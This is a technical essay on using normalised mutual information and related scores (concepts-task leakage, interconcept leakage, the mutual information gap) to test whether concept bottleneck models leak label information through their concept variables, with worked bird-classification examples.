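# Normalised mutual information as a test of whether learned representations follow annotated concepts and the task label

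## Concept bottleneck models, mutual information and what faithful means

Concept-based models are neural networks that use properties named by people to reach their answer. Given a photograph of a bird, such a model first estimates whether the bird has black wings, a striped belly or a pointed beak, and then predicts the species from those estimates. The named properties are the *concepts*, which people annotate in the training data, and the final answer is the *task label*. These models are appealing because a person can read the estimates to see what the answer is based on, and correct any that are wrong.

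In a concept bottleneck model, the variable named "black wings" should carry information about black wings and little else, but it often carries more. A model can predict every annotated concept correctly and still pass further information about the species through the same variables, because a number such as 0.83 can encode more than a yes or no. This extra information is usually called *leakage*. One way to measure it is normalised mutual information (NMI), which expresses how much one variable reveals about another as a fraction of what there is to know. NMI can be used to check whether the model's "black wings" variable reveals more about the species than the "black wings" annotation does.

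The problem may not show up in accuracy figures at all. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on 3dshapes, a set of synthetic images of simple solids. Both models scored 1.000 on the concepts and 1.000 on the task. The researchers then replaced the models' concept values with the annotated ones, which should be harmless when the concepts are already right. One model matched the accuracy of a classifier trained on the annotations, but the other scored 67 percentage points below that classifier.

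### How a concept bottleneck model works

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it from work on face and animal recognition a decade earlier. An encoder $g$ maps the input $x$ to $k$ learned concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, one for each annotated concept in $c$. A head $f$ then predicts the task label from the learned concepts, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The head has no other access to the input, so whatever influences the prediction must pass through the bottleneck $\hat{c}$. An ordinary network can be turned into a CBM by resizing one layer to $k$ units and adding a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept. The annotations are needed only for training.

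Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- *Independent.* The encoder learns to predict $c$ from $x$, and the head learns to predict $y$ from the annotated $c$. The two meet only at test time, when the head receives $\hat{c}$ in place of $c$.
- *Sequential.* The encoder learns in the same way and then stays fixed, while the head learns from the encoder's outputs.
- *Joint.* Both parts learn together, by minimising $L_y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_c(g(x), c)$, where $L_y$ is the error on the task, $L_c$ the error on the concepts, and $\lambda$ the weight of the concepts.

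When $\lambda$ is zero, the joint model is an ordinary network whose middle layer has $k$ units. Raising $\lambda$ keeps the learned concepts closer to their annotations. Joint training is the only one of these arrangements that trains the encoder on the task error, which directly rewards the encoder for putting extra information about $y$ into $\hat{c}$.

The form of the learned concepts matters as much as the training. Parisini and colleagues use *hard* CBM for a model with binary learned concepts and independent training, *soft* CBM for joint training with probabilities between 0 and 1, and *logit* CBM for joint training with unbounded scores, the raw numbers from which a network computes its probabilities. (Concept embedding models, or CEMs, go further and give each concept a whole vector.)

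The usual test bed is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers annotated each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes. They were not birders, so one might call a belly red where another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues replaced these annotations with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are annotated with black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left the 112 that most later work uses. As a result of the vote, a bird's annotated concepts depend only on its species and no longer on the photograph. The set is also *complete*, meaning that the concepts together determine the task label. Parisini and colleagues trained a head on the annotated attributes alone, and it reached an accuracy of 1.000.

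On CUB, Koh and colleagues' joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for an ordinary network with no concept training. The joint model also made slightly fewer errors on the attributes (3.1% against 3.4%). These error rates favour joint training over independent or sequential training, but they don't measure what else the 112 variables carry.

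Unlike a network with a few extra outputs, a CBM allows interventions. An *intervention* replaces a learned concept with its annotated value and runs the head again to see how the prediction changes. This changes only a value inside the model, so it doesn't show what would happen if the bird's wings really changed colour. Binary values and probabilities can be replaced directly. Logits have no obvious value for "true", so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th if it is absent. They also corrected related attributes together, reasoning that a person asked about wing colour will name the colour rather than answer a separate question about each one. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for CBMs, also limits the number of corrections because a user's time is limited.

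Interventions often help a great deal. In Koh and colleagues' other application, grading arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint x-ray model with a very low concept weight, $\lambda = 0.01$, supplying the correct concepts made its predictions slightly worse.

### How leakage came to light

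That exception looked like a matter of poor tuning until 2021, when two groups showed that something more general was going on.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the same knee x-rays but reduced the bottleneck to a single concept. They compared the resulting models with an "oracle", a head that receives the true value of that concept. If the bottleneck works, the model shouldn't beat the oracle by much. The joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, well below the oracle's 0.59 to 0.80. A joint model with all ten concepts reached 0.42, so adding the other nine concepts barely improved on the best single-concept model. The single variable already contained most of the information about the grade that the model could extract, regardless of which concept it was named after.

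Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and considered the sequential and independent models to be about as good as the oracle. However, the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, even though their encoders were trained without the task.

They also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, for concepts on CUB. Under both joint and independent training, the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They concede that saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs, and I think such maps would be a poor guide to leakage.

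CUB's species-level annotation is another possible explanation, because if every crow is annotated as having black wings, any feature that identifies a crow predicts that annotation as well as the wings do.

A month later Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a model without joint training. It had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then deleted every four and five from the data, so both annotations were always "no" and a head that used them could only guess, with 50% accuracy. The sequential model got 69%. An encoder's probability for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so it preserves part of the image's position among the other digits, and the head can use that position to predict something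 unrelated. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reproduced the effect with four clusters of points in a plane and a concept designed to be useless for predicting the label. Accuracy was 0.856 with probabilities and 0.495 when they were rounded to 0 or 1.

The problem is worse when concepts are missing. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task whose label is positive when at least two of three numbers are positive, and gave a joint model concepts for only two of the numbers. The model's AUC (a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network using the true values of those two concepts. Each of the model's two concept variables also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

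All these experiments infer leakage from a task score that is higher than it should be. This is convincing when the designer knows what the score should be, as with the deleted digits. It is less useful on a real dataset with a hundred concepts, where we want to know which variables leak and how much.

### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

Information theory supplies quantities that apply to one variable at a time. The *entropy* of a variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value:

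$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats when they are natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

The *mutual information* (MI) of $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing one reduces the entropy of the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

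Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. If a friend reports the toss of a fair coin and is wrong one time in ten, the report carries $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits of information about the toss. MI is symmetric, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and captures any kind of dependence, whereas a correlation coefficient captures only linear dependence. MI also does not depend on how the values are named, so a friend who always reports the opposite result still provides the full 1 bit.

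*Conditional mutual information* is the same quantity when a third variable $Z$ is already known:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$$

Conditioning on a third variable can raise or lower MI. For example, two independent fair coin flips have zero MI, but given whether they match, each flip determines the other, so their conditional MI is 1 bit. For the task label $y$, learned concepts $\hat{c}$ and annotated concepts $c$, the conditional MI $I(y;\hat{c} \mid c)$ measures how much information the learned concepts provide about the label beyond all the annotations.

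In CUB, a concept's predicted probability can leak far more information about the species than the annotated concept contains. If the 200 species are about equally common, the entropy of the species is $\log_2 200$, or 7.6 bits. An attribute present in one photograph in ten, roughly the average for CUB, has an entropy of 0.47 bits, like the biased coin above. Since the species determines the attribute, all 0.47 bits are information about the species, about 6% of the total. A yes-or-no attribute can supply at most 1 bit, but a probability can supply more. Suppose the encoder gave crows 0.97 for black wings, ravens 0.83, and every other species its own number, always on the correct side of 0.5. Its accuracy on the concept would be perfect, and this one variable would also identify all 200 species.

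### Three questions in the word "faithful"

People who ask whether a learned concept is faithful may be asking any of three things:

1. Does the variable carry its concept?
2. Does it carry only its concept?
3. Does the head use it as that concept?

Concept accuracy is the usual measure of whether a variable carries its concept. An information-theoretic measure is $I(\hat{c}_i;c_i)/H(c_i)$, the fraction of the concept's entropy that the variable captures. The hypothetical black-wings variable passes both tests.

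It falls far short of carrying only its concept. The test is whether the learned concept $\hat{c}_i$ has more MI with the species, or with the other concepts, than the annotated concept $c_i$ has. Parisini and colleagues measure the first excess with the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and the second with the interconcept leakage score (ICL). They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in the variable for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will alter the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

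It is not obvious how strictly to interpret "only." In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the points of one class lie where nobody could determine the concept, so uncertainty about the concept is a good predictor of the label. Predicting the label from concept probabilities gave an accuracy of 0.997, while using rounded values gave 0.519. Some of the extra information in a probability, compared with a yes or no, is legitimate uncertainty about the concept, and a rule that forbids all extra information would forbid this too.

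MI scores address these first two questions directly. They don't test whether the head uses the variable as its concept, because they depend only on $\hat{c}$, $c$ and $y$. For example, in their x-ray experiments, Koh and colleagues replaced their independent model's head, a small nonlinear network, with a linear one. The encoder is trained separately in that model, so the learned concepts stayed the same, as did any MI between concepts and label. Interventions nevertheless became less effective, and they could not explain why.

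In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) distinguishes concept accuracy from *intervenability*, roughly whether task predictions improve as a user supplies more correct concepts. He argues that no property of the learned concepts alone can guarantee intervenability. His example is a CBM with additional unannotated variables beside the concepts. The concept values are cleanly separated into their own variables, but after ordinary joint training the head barely responds when someone corrects them.

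## How the scores are defined and normalised

A small example illustrates all the scores. Suppose half of all birds have black wings ($c_1$), half have a striped belly ($c_2$), and neither property predicts the other. The task label $y$ is 1 for any bird with at least one property, so $y = c_1$ OR $c_2$. The table lists the four equally common kinds of bird, with the value of a model's black-wings variable $\hat{c}_1$ for each.

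| Black wings, $c_1$ | Striped belly, $c_2$ | Label, $y$ | Learned concept, $\hat{c}_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, $\hat{c}_1$ correctly classifies the wings of every bird. But among birds without black wings, its value also differs between those with striped bellies (0.4) and those with plain ones (0.1). A head that predicts 1 whenever $\hat{c}_1$ is above 0.25 therefore gets every label right without a belly variable. This head fails under intervention because if a user replaces 0.4 with the annotated value of 0, the prediction changes from 1 to 0, although the correct label is still 1.

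Parisini and colleagues trained three models on an OR task of this kind. In the hard CBM, the values for the first concept clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a group near 0.5 where the model was uncertain. In a soft CBM with a concept weight of $\lambda = 1$, the values also varied with the other concept and the label, even though thresholding them at 0.5 gave essentially the same concept accuracy as in the hard CBM. When they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.01, the distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's.

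### Scores for a single learned concept

The basic scores divide a mutual information by the entropy of an annotated variable:

- The *own-concept score*, $I(\hat{c}_i;c_i)/H(c_i)$, is the fraction of the information in a concept that its learned variable captures.
- The *other-concept score*, $I(\hat{c}_i;c_j)/H(c_j)$ with $j \neq i$, is the fraction of another concept's information that the same variable captures.
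- The *label score*, $I(\hat{c}_i;y)/H(y)$, is the fraction of the label's information that it captures.

Each score is 0 when the learned concept and the annotated variable are independent, and 1 when the learned concept determines the annotated variable. These limits hold for any discrete annotation, even if the learned concept is a continuous number or a vector.

In the example, $\hat{c}_1$ determines $c_1$, so its own-concept score is 1. It also determines the belly pattern for the half of the birds without black wings but gives no information about it for the other half, so its score for $c_2$ is 0.5. The label is 1 for three birds in four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. $\hat{c}_1$ determines the label as well, so its label score is 1.

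A high label score doesn't by itself indicate leakage, because a useful concept should help to predict the label. The label is certain for birds with black wings and has 1 bit of uncertainty for birds without them. On average 0.5 bits remain, so the annotation removes 0.31 of the label's 0.81 bits of entropy, and $I(c_1;y)/H(y) = 0.384$.

Parisini and colleagues average each of these scores over concepts to study concept embedding models. Their printed formula for the other-concept average runs only over pairs with $j < i$, so it includes what $\hat{c}_2$ reveals about $c_1$ but omits what $\hat{c}_1$ reveals about $c_2$. If $\hat{c}_2$ is an exact copy of $c_2$, the formula gives 0 for the bird example, but 0.5 if the two concepts swap numbers. Averaging over both directions gives 0.25 with either numbering. The difference should mostly average out with many concepts in arbitrary order,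 but it may not with two or three.

### The concepts-task leakage score

The concepts-task leakage score subtracts the annotation's label score from that of the learned concept, and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\bigl(0,\ s(\hat{c}_i) - s(c_i)\bigr)$$

where $s(z) = I(z;y)/H(y)$ is the label score of a variable $z$.

For the black-wings variable this is $1 - 0.384 = 0.616$. Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage as the unnormalised condition $I(\hat{c}_i;y) > I(c_i;y)$. CTL divides both terms by $H(y)$, which changes the scale but not the sign, so CTL is positive exactly when this condition holds.

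The CTL scale depends on the task. The 0.616 in the example corresponds to half a bit of extra information about a label with 0.81 bits of entropy. On CUB, where the species label has about 7.6 bits, the same half bit would give a CTL of 0.07. CTL is therefore suitable for comparing models trained on the same task, but it is a poor guide to whether a bird classifier leaks more than an x-ray model. Its maximum also varies, because a learned concept can add only information about the label that the annotation doesn't already provide. In the OR task, the maximum is 0.616.

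The score for a whole model is the average over its $k$ concepts:

$$\mathrm{CTL} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{CTL}_i$$

If $\hat{c}_2$ copies $c_2$ exactly, the model in the example has a CTL of 0.308. Parisini and colleagues suggest a weighted average where some concepts matter more than others. A plain average can hide a serious leak among many clean variables. If one attribute's variable in a CUB model identified all 200 species and the other 111 variables matched their annotations, the leaking variable would have a CTL of about 0.94, but the model's average would be 0.008. The scores for individual concepts are therefore worth reporting. When Parisini and colleagues plotted them, they found leakage spread unevenly across concepts.

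Parisini and colleagues set negative differences to zero because they regard them as a sign of poor concept learning, not leakage. This also stops a badly learned concept from cancelling out a leaking one in the average. Gains and losses can still cancel within one variable, though. For example, if the "black wings" variable is a copy of the striped-belly annotation, and belly pattern predicts the label exactly as well as wing colour does, CTL is zero even though the variable carries no information about wings. The own-concept score is also zero, which shows that the concept is missing. CTL should therefore always be read alongside a measure of whether the variable carries its concept.

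*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) uses the same CTL to evaluate models that classify image-text pairs, but changes it for training. It adds the squared difference to the training loss without setting negative values to zero. Setting them to zero would leave the optimiser with no signal whenever a learned concept was less informative about the label than its annotation. The squared difference penalises this lost information as well as leakage.

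### The interconcept leakage score

The interconcept leakage score compares two learned concepts with the two corresponding annotations:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\ N(\hat{c}_i,\hat{c}_j) - N(c_i,c_j)\bigr)$$

where $N(u,v) = I(u;v)/\sqrt{H(u)H(v)}$ is the NMI of two variables with the geometric mean of their entropies as the denominator.

Subtracting the annotated term is necessary because real concepts are often related. If most birds with black wings also have black tails, accurate variables for wing colour and tail colour should share information.

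The black-wings variable takes three values, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. If $\hat{c}_2$ copies $c_2$, the two learned concepts share 0.5 bits while the annotations share none, and

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{12} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.5 \times 1}} = 0.408$$

The score for concept $i$ is the average of $\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}$ over the other $k-1$ concepts, and the model's score is the average of the concept scores. With only two concepts, all of these scores equal 0.408.

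That includes the score for $\hat{c}_2$, which is a perfect copy of its annotation. ICL is symmetric, so it can show that two variables share too much information, but not which one causes the excess. The other-concept score can show this, because it is 0.5 for $\hat{c}_1$ with respect to the belly and 0 for $\hat{c}_2$ with respect to the wings.

Moreau and colleagues write ICL differently, dividing both mutual informations by the entropies of the learned concepts:

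$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ N(\hat{c}_i,\hat{c}_j) - \frac{I(c_i;c_j)}{\sqrt{H(\hat{c}_i)H(\hat{c}_j)}}\Bigr)$$

The two formulas agree when the annotations are independent, as in the bird example, but they can differ when the annotations are related. Suppose two yes-or-no annotations always agree and each has 1 bit of entropy, while the two learned concepts are the same three-valued number, with 1.5 bits of entropy. The annotations then share 1 bit and the learned concepts share 1.5 bits. The formula of Parisini and colleagues gives $1.5/1.5 - 1/1 = 0$, because the overlap is complete in both pairs. The version used by Moreau and colleagues gives $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$, because it divides the half-bit difference by the entropy of a learned concept. Results from the two papers are not interchangeable, even though both use the same name for the score.

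### What CTL and ICL pick up

Small changes to $\hat{c}_1$ show how the scores differ. In every row below, $\hat{c}_2$ is an exact copy of $c_2$.

| Version of $\hat{c}_1$ | Own concept | Other concept | Label | $\mathrm{CTL}_1$ | $\mathrm{ICL}_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of $c_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.384 | 0 | 0 |
| Original example: shows the belly only when the wings are not black | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.616 | 0.408 |
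| Shows the belly only when the wings are black | 1 | 0.5 | 0.384 | 0 | 0.408 |
| Shows the belly for every bird | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.616 | 0.707 |
| Original example, but with lighting also encoded when the wings are black | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.616 | 0.354 |
| Exact copy of $c_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.384 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third versions carry the same half bit about the belly. In the second it settles the label, since belly pattern matters only for birds without black wings. In the third it appears where the label is already certain, so CTL is zero. Neither score alone would detect and distinguish both cases. (Conditional leakage, $I(y;\hat{c} \mid c)$, is zero in every row, because the two annotations together determine the label.)

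In the fifth version, $\hat{c}_1$ is 0.88 for black-winged birds in dim photographs and 0.92 for those in bright ones, with both kinds equally common. Lighting is unrelated to the belly and the label, so $\hat{c}_1$ carries as much information about them as before. But the added lighting information raises its entropy from 1.5 to 2 bits, which lowers ICL from 0.408 to 0.354 and makes the variable look less leaky.

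This matters for the rule that Parisini and colleagues propose for ranking two models. Their Leakage Criterion concludes that model A leaks more than model B if either condition holds:

- Both CTL and ICL are higher in A, with high statistical confidence.
- One of them is higher in A with high confidence, and the values of the other are statistically compatible.

The criterion is a sufficient condition for greater leakage. If one score is higher in model A and the other is higher in model B, it doesn't determine which model has greater leakage.

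If the values in the table are treated as exact, the criterion ranks the original example as leakier than the version that shows the belly only on black-winged birds, because its CTL is higher and its ICL is the same. Once the original example also encodes lighting, its CTL is still higher but its ICL is lower, so the criterion no longer ranks the two. The leaked belly information is unchanged, and ICL is lower only because its denominator has changed.

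### The mutual information gap

Similar scores appeared earlier in work on *disentanglement*, the attempt to learn representations in which each variable corresponds to one property of the data. Chen, Li and colleagues studied variational autoencoders (VAEs) in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018). A VAE compresses an input into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. It learns without annotations, so nobody knows in advance which number corresponds to which property. Earlier disentanglement scores relied on training a classifier, and Chen and colleagues wanted a score that didn't depend on its settings.

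Their *mutual information gap* (MIG) asks how far the most informative learned variable for each property is ahead of the runner-up. In the notation used here,

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{H(c_i)}\left(I(\hat{c}_{m(i)};c_i) - \max_{j \neq m(i)} I(\hat{c}_j;c_i)\right)$$

where $m(i)$ is the index of the learned variable with the most information about $c_i$. The score lies between 0 and 1.

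Chen and colleagues give two reasons for using a gap instead of simply averaging the highest NMI for each property. First, if two variables each mix wing colour and belly pattern, both may be fairly informative about both properties, which would make the gap small. Second, the gap penalises redundancy, since no other variable needs to represent a property once one variable does so reliably.

In the original bird example, with $\hat{c}_2$ again copying $c_2$, the gap for black wings is $1 - 0 = 1$. The gap for the striped belly is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, because $\hat{c}_1$ also carries half of the information about the belly. The two gaps average to a MIG of 0.75. The version that shows the belly only when the wings are black also scores 0.75, because MIG does not use the task label.

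Another flaw of MIG, reported in *FAVAE* (2019), which applies disentanglement to sequences, is that it can be large when a single variable captures all the factors. Suppose $\hat{c}_1$ has a different value for each of the four kinds of bird and $\hat{c}_2$ is constant. Then $\hat{c}_1$ is the best variable for both concepts, the runner-up carries no information, and MIG reaches its maximum of 1. *FAVAE* excluded such cases from its experiments. The remedy is easier in a concept bottleneck model, because the designer has already assigned a variable to each concept. Requiring $m(i) = i$ changes the two gaps to 1 and $-1$, so their average is zero.

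MIG also has no baseline for concepts that are truly related. If two yes-or-no concepts, each present in half the inputs, agree nine times in ten, they share 0.53 bits. Even exact copies of the annotations would then have a MIG of only 0.47, though their ICL would correctly be zero.

Chen and colleagues could avoid this problem in their controlled tests by sampling the properties independently, which is rarely possible with natural data. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person's employer and city of work are correlated, although standard disentanglement methods assume independent factors. The paper still uses MIG to check features extracted from the language model GPT-2 against annotated relations such as "birth city". Features learned without those annotations had a MIG of 0.000 for all six relations in the simpler task. Correlated relations might lower a score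 somewhat, but a gap of zero for every relation means that no single feature stood out for any of them.

*On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) reports MIG but divides each gap by the sum of the mutual informations between the concept and all the learned variables, instead of by the concept's entropy. In the bird example, this lowers the belly gap from 0.5 to 0.33 and the average from 0.75 to 0.67. The effect is worse when the variables carry little information about a concept. If one variable carries 0.01 bits about a concept with about 1 bit of entropy and the others carry none, the normalised gap is 1 with this denominator and about 0.01 with entropy.

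### Which entropy to divide by

Several other denominators are common, and each gives a different score for the match between $\hat{c}_1$ and $c_1$ in the original example, where the mutual information is 1 bit.

| Denominator | Size in bits | NMI of $\hat{c}_1$ and $c_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the annotation, $H(c_1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean of $H(c_1)$ and $H(\hat{c}_1)$ | 1.25 | 0.80 |
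| Geometric mean of the two | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| Larger of the two | 1.5 | 0.67 |

(The smaller of the two is also a possible denominator. Here it equals $H(c_1)$.)

The choice of normaliser is easy to overlook because many people compute NMI with a software library. In scikit-learn, *sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score* uses the arithmetic mean by default and does not correct for chance. It can return 0.80 for a variable that completely determines its concept.

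Dividing the mutual information by $H(c_1)$ gives the share of the concept's information that the variable retains, here all of it. Dividing it by $H(\hat{c}_1)$ gives the share of the variable's information that concerns the concept, here two thirds. The remaining third is the half bit about the belly. A symmetric NMI combines these two shares. It is their harmonic mean if the denominator is the arithmetic mean of the entropies, their geometric mean if the denominator is the geometric mean of the entropies, and the smaller share if the denominator is the larger entropy.

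A symmetric score therefore falls both when a variable contains surplus information and when it has lost part of its concept. For example, a variable that records only a yes or no for the concept, and is wrong for 3.1% of birds with errors equally common in both directions, has an NMI of 0.80 with every denominator in the table. $\hat{c}_1$ has the same score with the arithmetic mean, a slightly higher one with the geometric mean, and a lower one with the larger entropy. The arithmetic score alone can't distinguish a model that leaks from one that makes mistakes.

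### The argument for the ground-truth entropy

In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) argue that such disagreements are a reason to abandon symmetric denominators. They consider algorithms that sort objects into groups, such as communities in a network, and use mutual information to compare each algorithm's groups with the known correct ones.

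In their view, normalising should only put the score on a convenient scale. A symmetric denominator can also change how candidate groupings rank, because it includes the candidate's own entropy, which varies between candidates. One candidate can therefore carry more information about the truth than another and still get a lower score. Different symmetric denominators can also favour different candidates.

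Their solution is to divide by the entropy of the ground truth alone. A divisor that never alters the ranking of candidates can't depend on the candidate, and a perfect match must score 1. Together these requirements leave only the ground-truth entropy. For a candidate $\hat{c}$ and a ground truth $c$, the ratio of the usual arithmetic score to theirs is

$$\frac{H(c)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(c)+H(\hat{c})\right]}$$

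The ratio falls as the candidate's entropy rises, so the arithmetic score penalises complex candidates. In the bird example it is $1/1.25 = 0.80$.

Jerdee and colleagues also defend the asymmetry of their score. If one person labels people by city and another by country, you can work out the country from the city but not the reverse. Similarly, the value of the black-wings variable determines whether the wings are black, but you can't work out that value from the annotation.

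Jerdee and colleagues propose changing the mutual information itself as well as the denominator, because the standard version favours candidates with too many groups. An algorithm that puts every object in its own group has found no structure, yet its standard mutual information with the truth is the maximum possible. Their *reduced* mutual information subtracts the information needed to describe how the two groupings overlap, which gives zero when every object has its own group.

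They tested community-finding algorithms on artificial networks with known groups. One setting of an algorithm called modularity maximisation produced far too many groups in many of these networks, yet standard NMI with a symmetric denominator often gave that setting a higher score than one that produced fewer groups. Changing only the denominator, to the ground-truth entropy, made this bias worse because it removed a penalty on complexity that had partly offset it. They recommend the measure only with both changes. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman have since released a Python package that includes the reduced measure and the asymmetric denominator.

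### Does the argument carry over to learned concepts?

Dividing by the entropy of the annotated variable largely suits scores that compare a learned concept with an annotation, because the annotation is fixed and the score measures how much of it each candidate captures. The own-concept, other-concept and label scores already do this, as do MIG and CTL. A change in any of these scores therefore reflects a change in mutual information, not in the denominator.

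Learned probabilities make the case stronger. Groups are discrete, so their entropy is well defined. A probability can take a continuum of values, and its entropy as a discrete variable depends on how finely someone rounds it. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two decimal places give about 6.6 bits and four give about 13.3 bits. Even if such a variable determines a 1-bit concept perfectly, the arithmetic NMI falls from 0.26 to 0.14 as the rounding becomes finer. Dividing by $H(c)$ gives 1 both times. (Parisini and colleagues avoid rounding by using an estimator for continuous data, which has complications of its own.)

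The idea that one number can summarise the match doesn't carry over to learned concepts. When Jerdee and colleagues grade an algorithm, extra groups are a mistake. In a learned concept, extra values may carry the leaked information that the test is meant to find, and the own-concept score doesn't detect them because it divides by $H(c)$. The reduced measure wouldn't help much. Describing how three values of $\hat{c}_1$ overlap with two values of $c_1$ takes a few bits for the whole dataset, while the total mutual information grows by 1 bit with every bird, so with thousands of photographs the correction would hardly affect the score of 1. It corrects for having many groups relative to the amount of data, but real leakage can persist however much data there is.

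The surplus information therefore needs separate scores, each measuring what the variable reveals about a specific thing it shouldn't, as CTL does for the label. For the black-wings variable, the own-concept score of 1 and the CTL of 0.616 are more informative than an NMI of 0.80, because they show that the variable has kept the information about its concept and gained information about the label.

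ICL is the difficult case because both variables in its first term are learned, so neither is the ground truth. Jerdee and colleagues accept that a symmetric measure may be preferable for comparing two candidates directly. But ICL is then used to compare models, and its denominator changes with the model, which is how irrelevant lighting lowered the score in the bird example.

An alternative is to subtract the annotations' own overlap from the other-concept score:

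$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;c_j)-I(c_i;c_j)}{H(c_j)}\right)$$

In the original example, this score is 0.5 for $\hat{c}_1$ and 0 for $\hat{c}_2$, so it identifies the leaking variable. Encoding the lighting changes neither value. But the score measures only information about annotated concepts. If the black-wings and striped-belly variables both encoded lighting, ICL could detect this shared information, but this score would not.

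## What the scores can and cannot establish in theory

The scores in the bird example are exact because we fixed the probability of each kind of bird. Scores on real data also have sampling error, but several limits would remain even with unlimited data. We can find these limits with a little algebra on the true distribution.

### Information gained minus information lost

By the *chain rule*, the information that two variables jointly give about a third equals what the first gives plus what the second adds to it. Taking $c_i$ and $\hat{c}_i$ in both orders gives

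$$I(c_i;y) + I(\hat{c}_i;y \mid c_i) = I(\hat{c}_i;y) + I(c_i;y \mid \hat{c}_i)$$

because both sides equal the information that the pair gives about the label. Rearranged, this becomes

$$I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y) = I(\hat{c}_i;y \mid c_i) - I(c_i;y \mid \hat{c}_i)$$

The left side is $H(y)$ times CTL, before negative values are set to zero. The first term on the right is the information gained, which is what the learned concept adds about the label once the annotation is known. The second is the information lost, which is what the annotation still adds about the label once the learned concept is known. CTL measures only the difference between these two terms.

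In the original bird example, no information is lost, because $\hat{c}_1$ determines $c_1$. The gain is 0.5 bits, and dividing it by the label's entropy of 0.81 bits gives 0.616, as before.

CTL can miss leakage when the model's concept variable loses as much information about the task label as it gains. Suppose wing colour and bill shape are independent, each splits the birds in half, and together they identify four species. Only wing colour, $c$, is annotated. Let $r$ be the bill shape, so that $y = (c, r)$ and $H(y)$ is 2 bits. If the model's wing variable records the bill shape instead, $\hat{c} = r$, it gains 1 bit about the bill and loses 1 bit about the wings. CTL is then zero even though 1 bit has leaked. The own-concept score is also zero, which reveals the problem.

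A partial swap is harder to spot. Suppose the wing variable is wrong about the wings for 3.1% of birds, and its exact value also reveals the bill shape for one bird in five. The errors remove 0.2 bits and the leak adds 0.2 bits, so CTL is again zero to three decimal places. The own-concept score is 0.80, the same as for a variable with that error rate but without the leak.

The two scores together do limit how much can be hidden. The information lost about the label can't exceed the uncertainty about the concept that remains given $\hat{c}_i$, which is $H(c_i) - I(\hat{c}_i;c_i)$. Therefore

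$$H(y)\,\mathrm{CTL}_i \;\le\; I(\hat{c}_i;y \mid c_i) \;\le\; H(y)\,\mathrm{CTL}_i + H(c_i) - I(\hat{c}_i;c_i)$$

A positive CTL thus guarantees a leak of at least that size. If the own-concept score is 1, the two limits are equal and CTL measures the gain exactly. In the partial swap, the limits are 0 and 0.2 bits, and the true leak equals the upper limit. On CUB, the hidden part is small relative to the label because a typical attribute contains only 0.47 bits that can be lost. With a yes-or-no label, the same 0.47 bits could be nearly half of the label's information.

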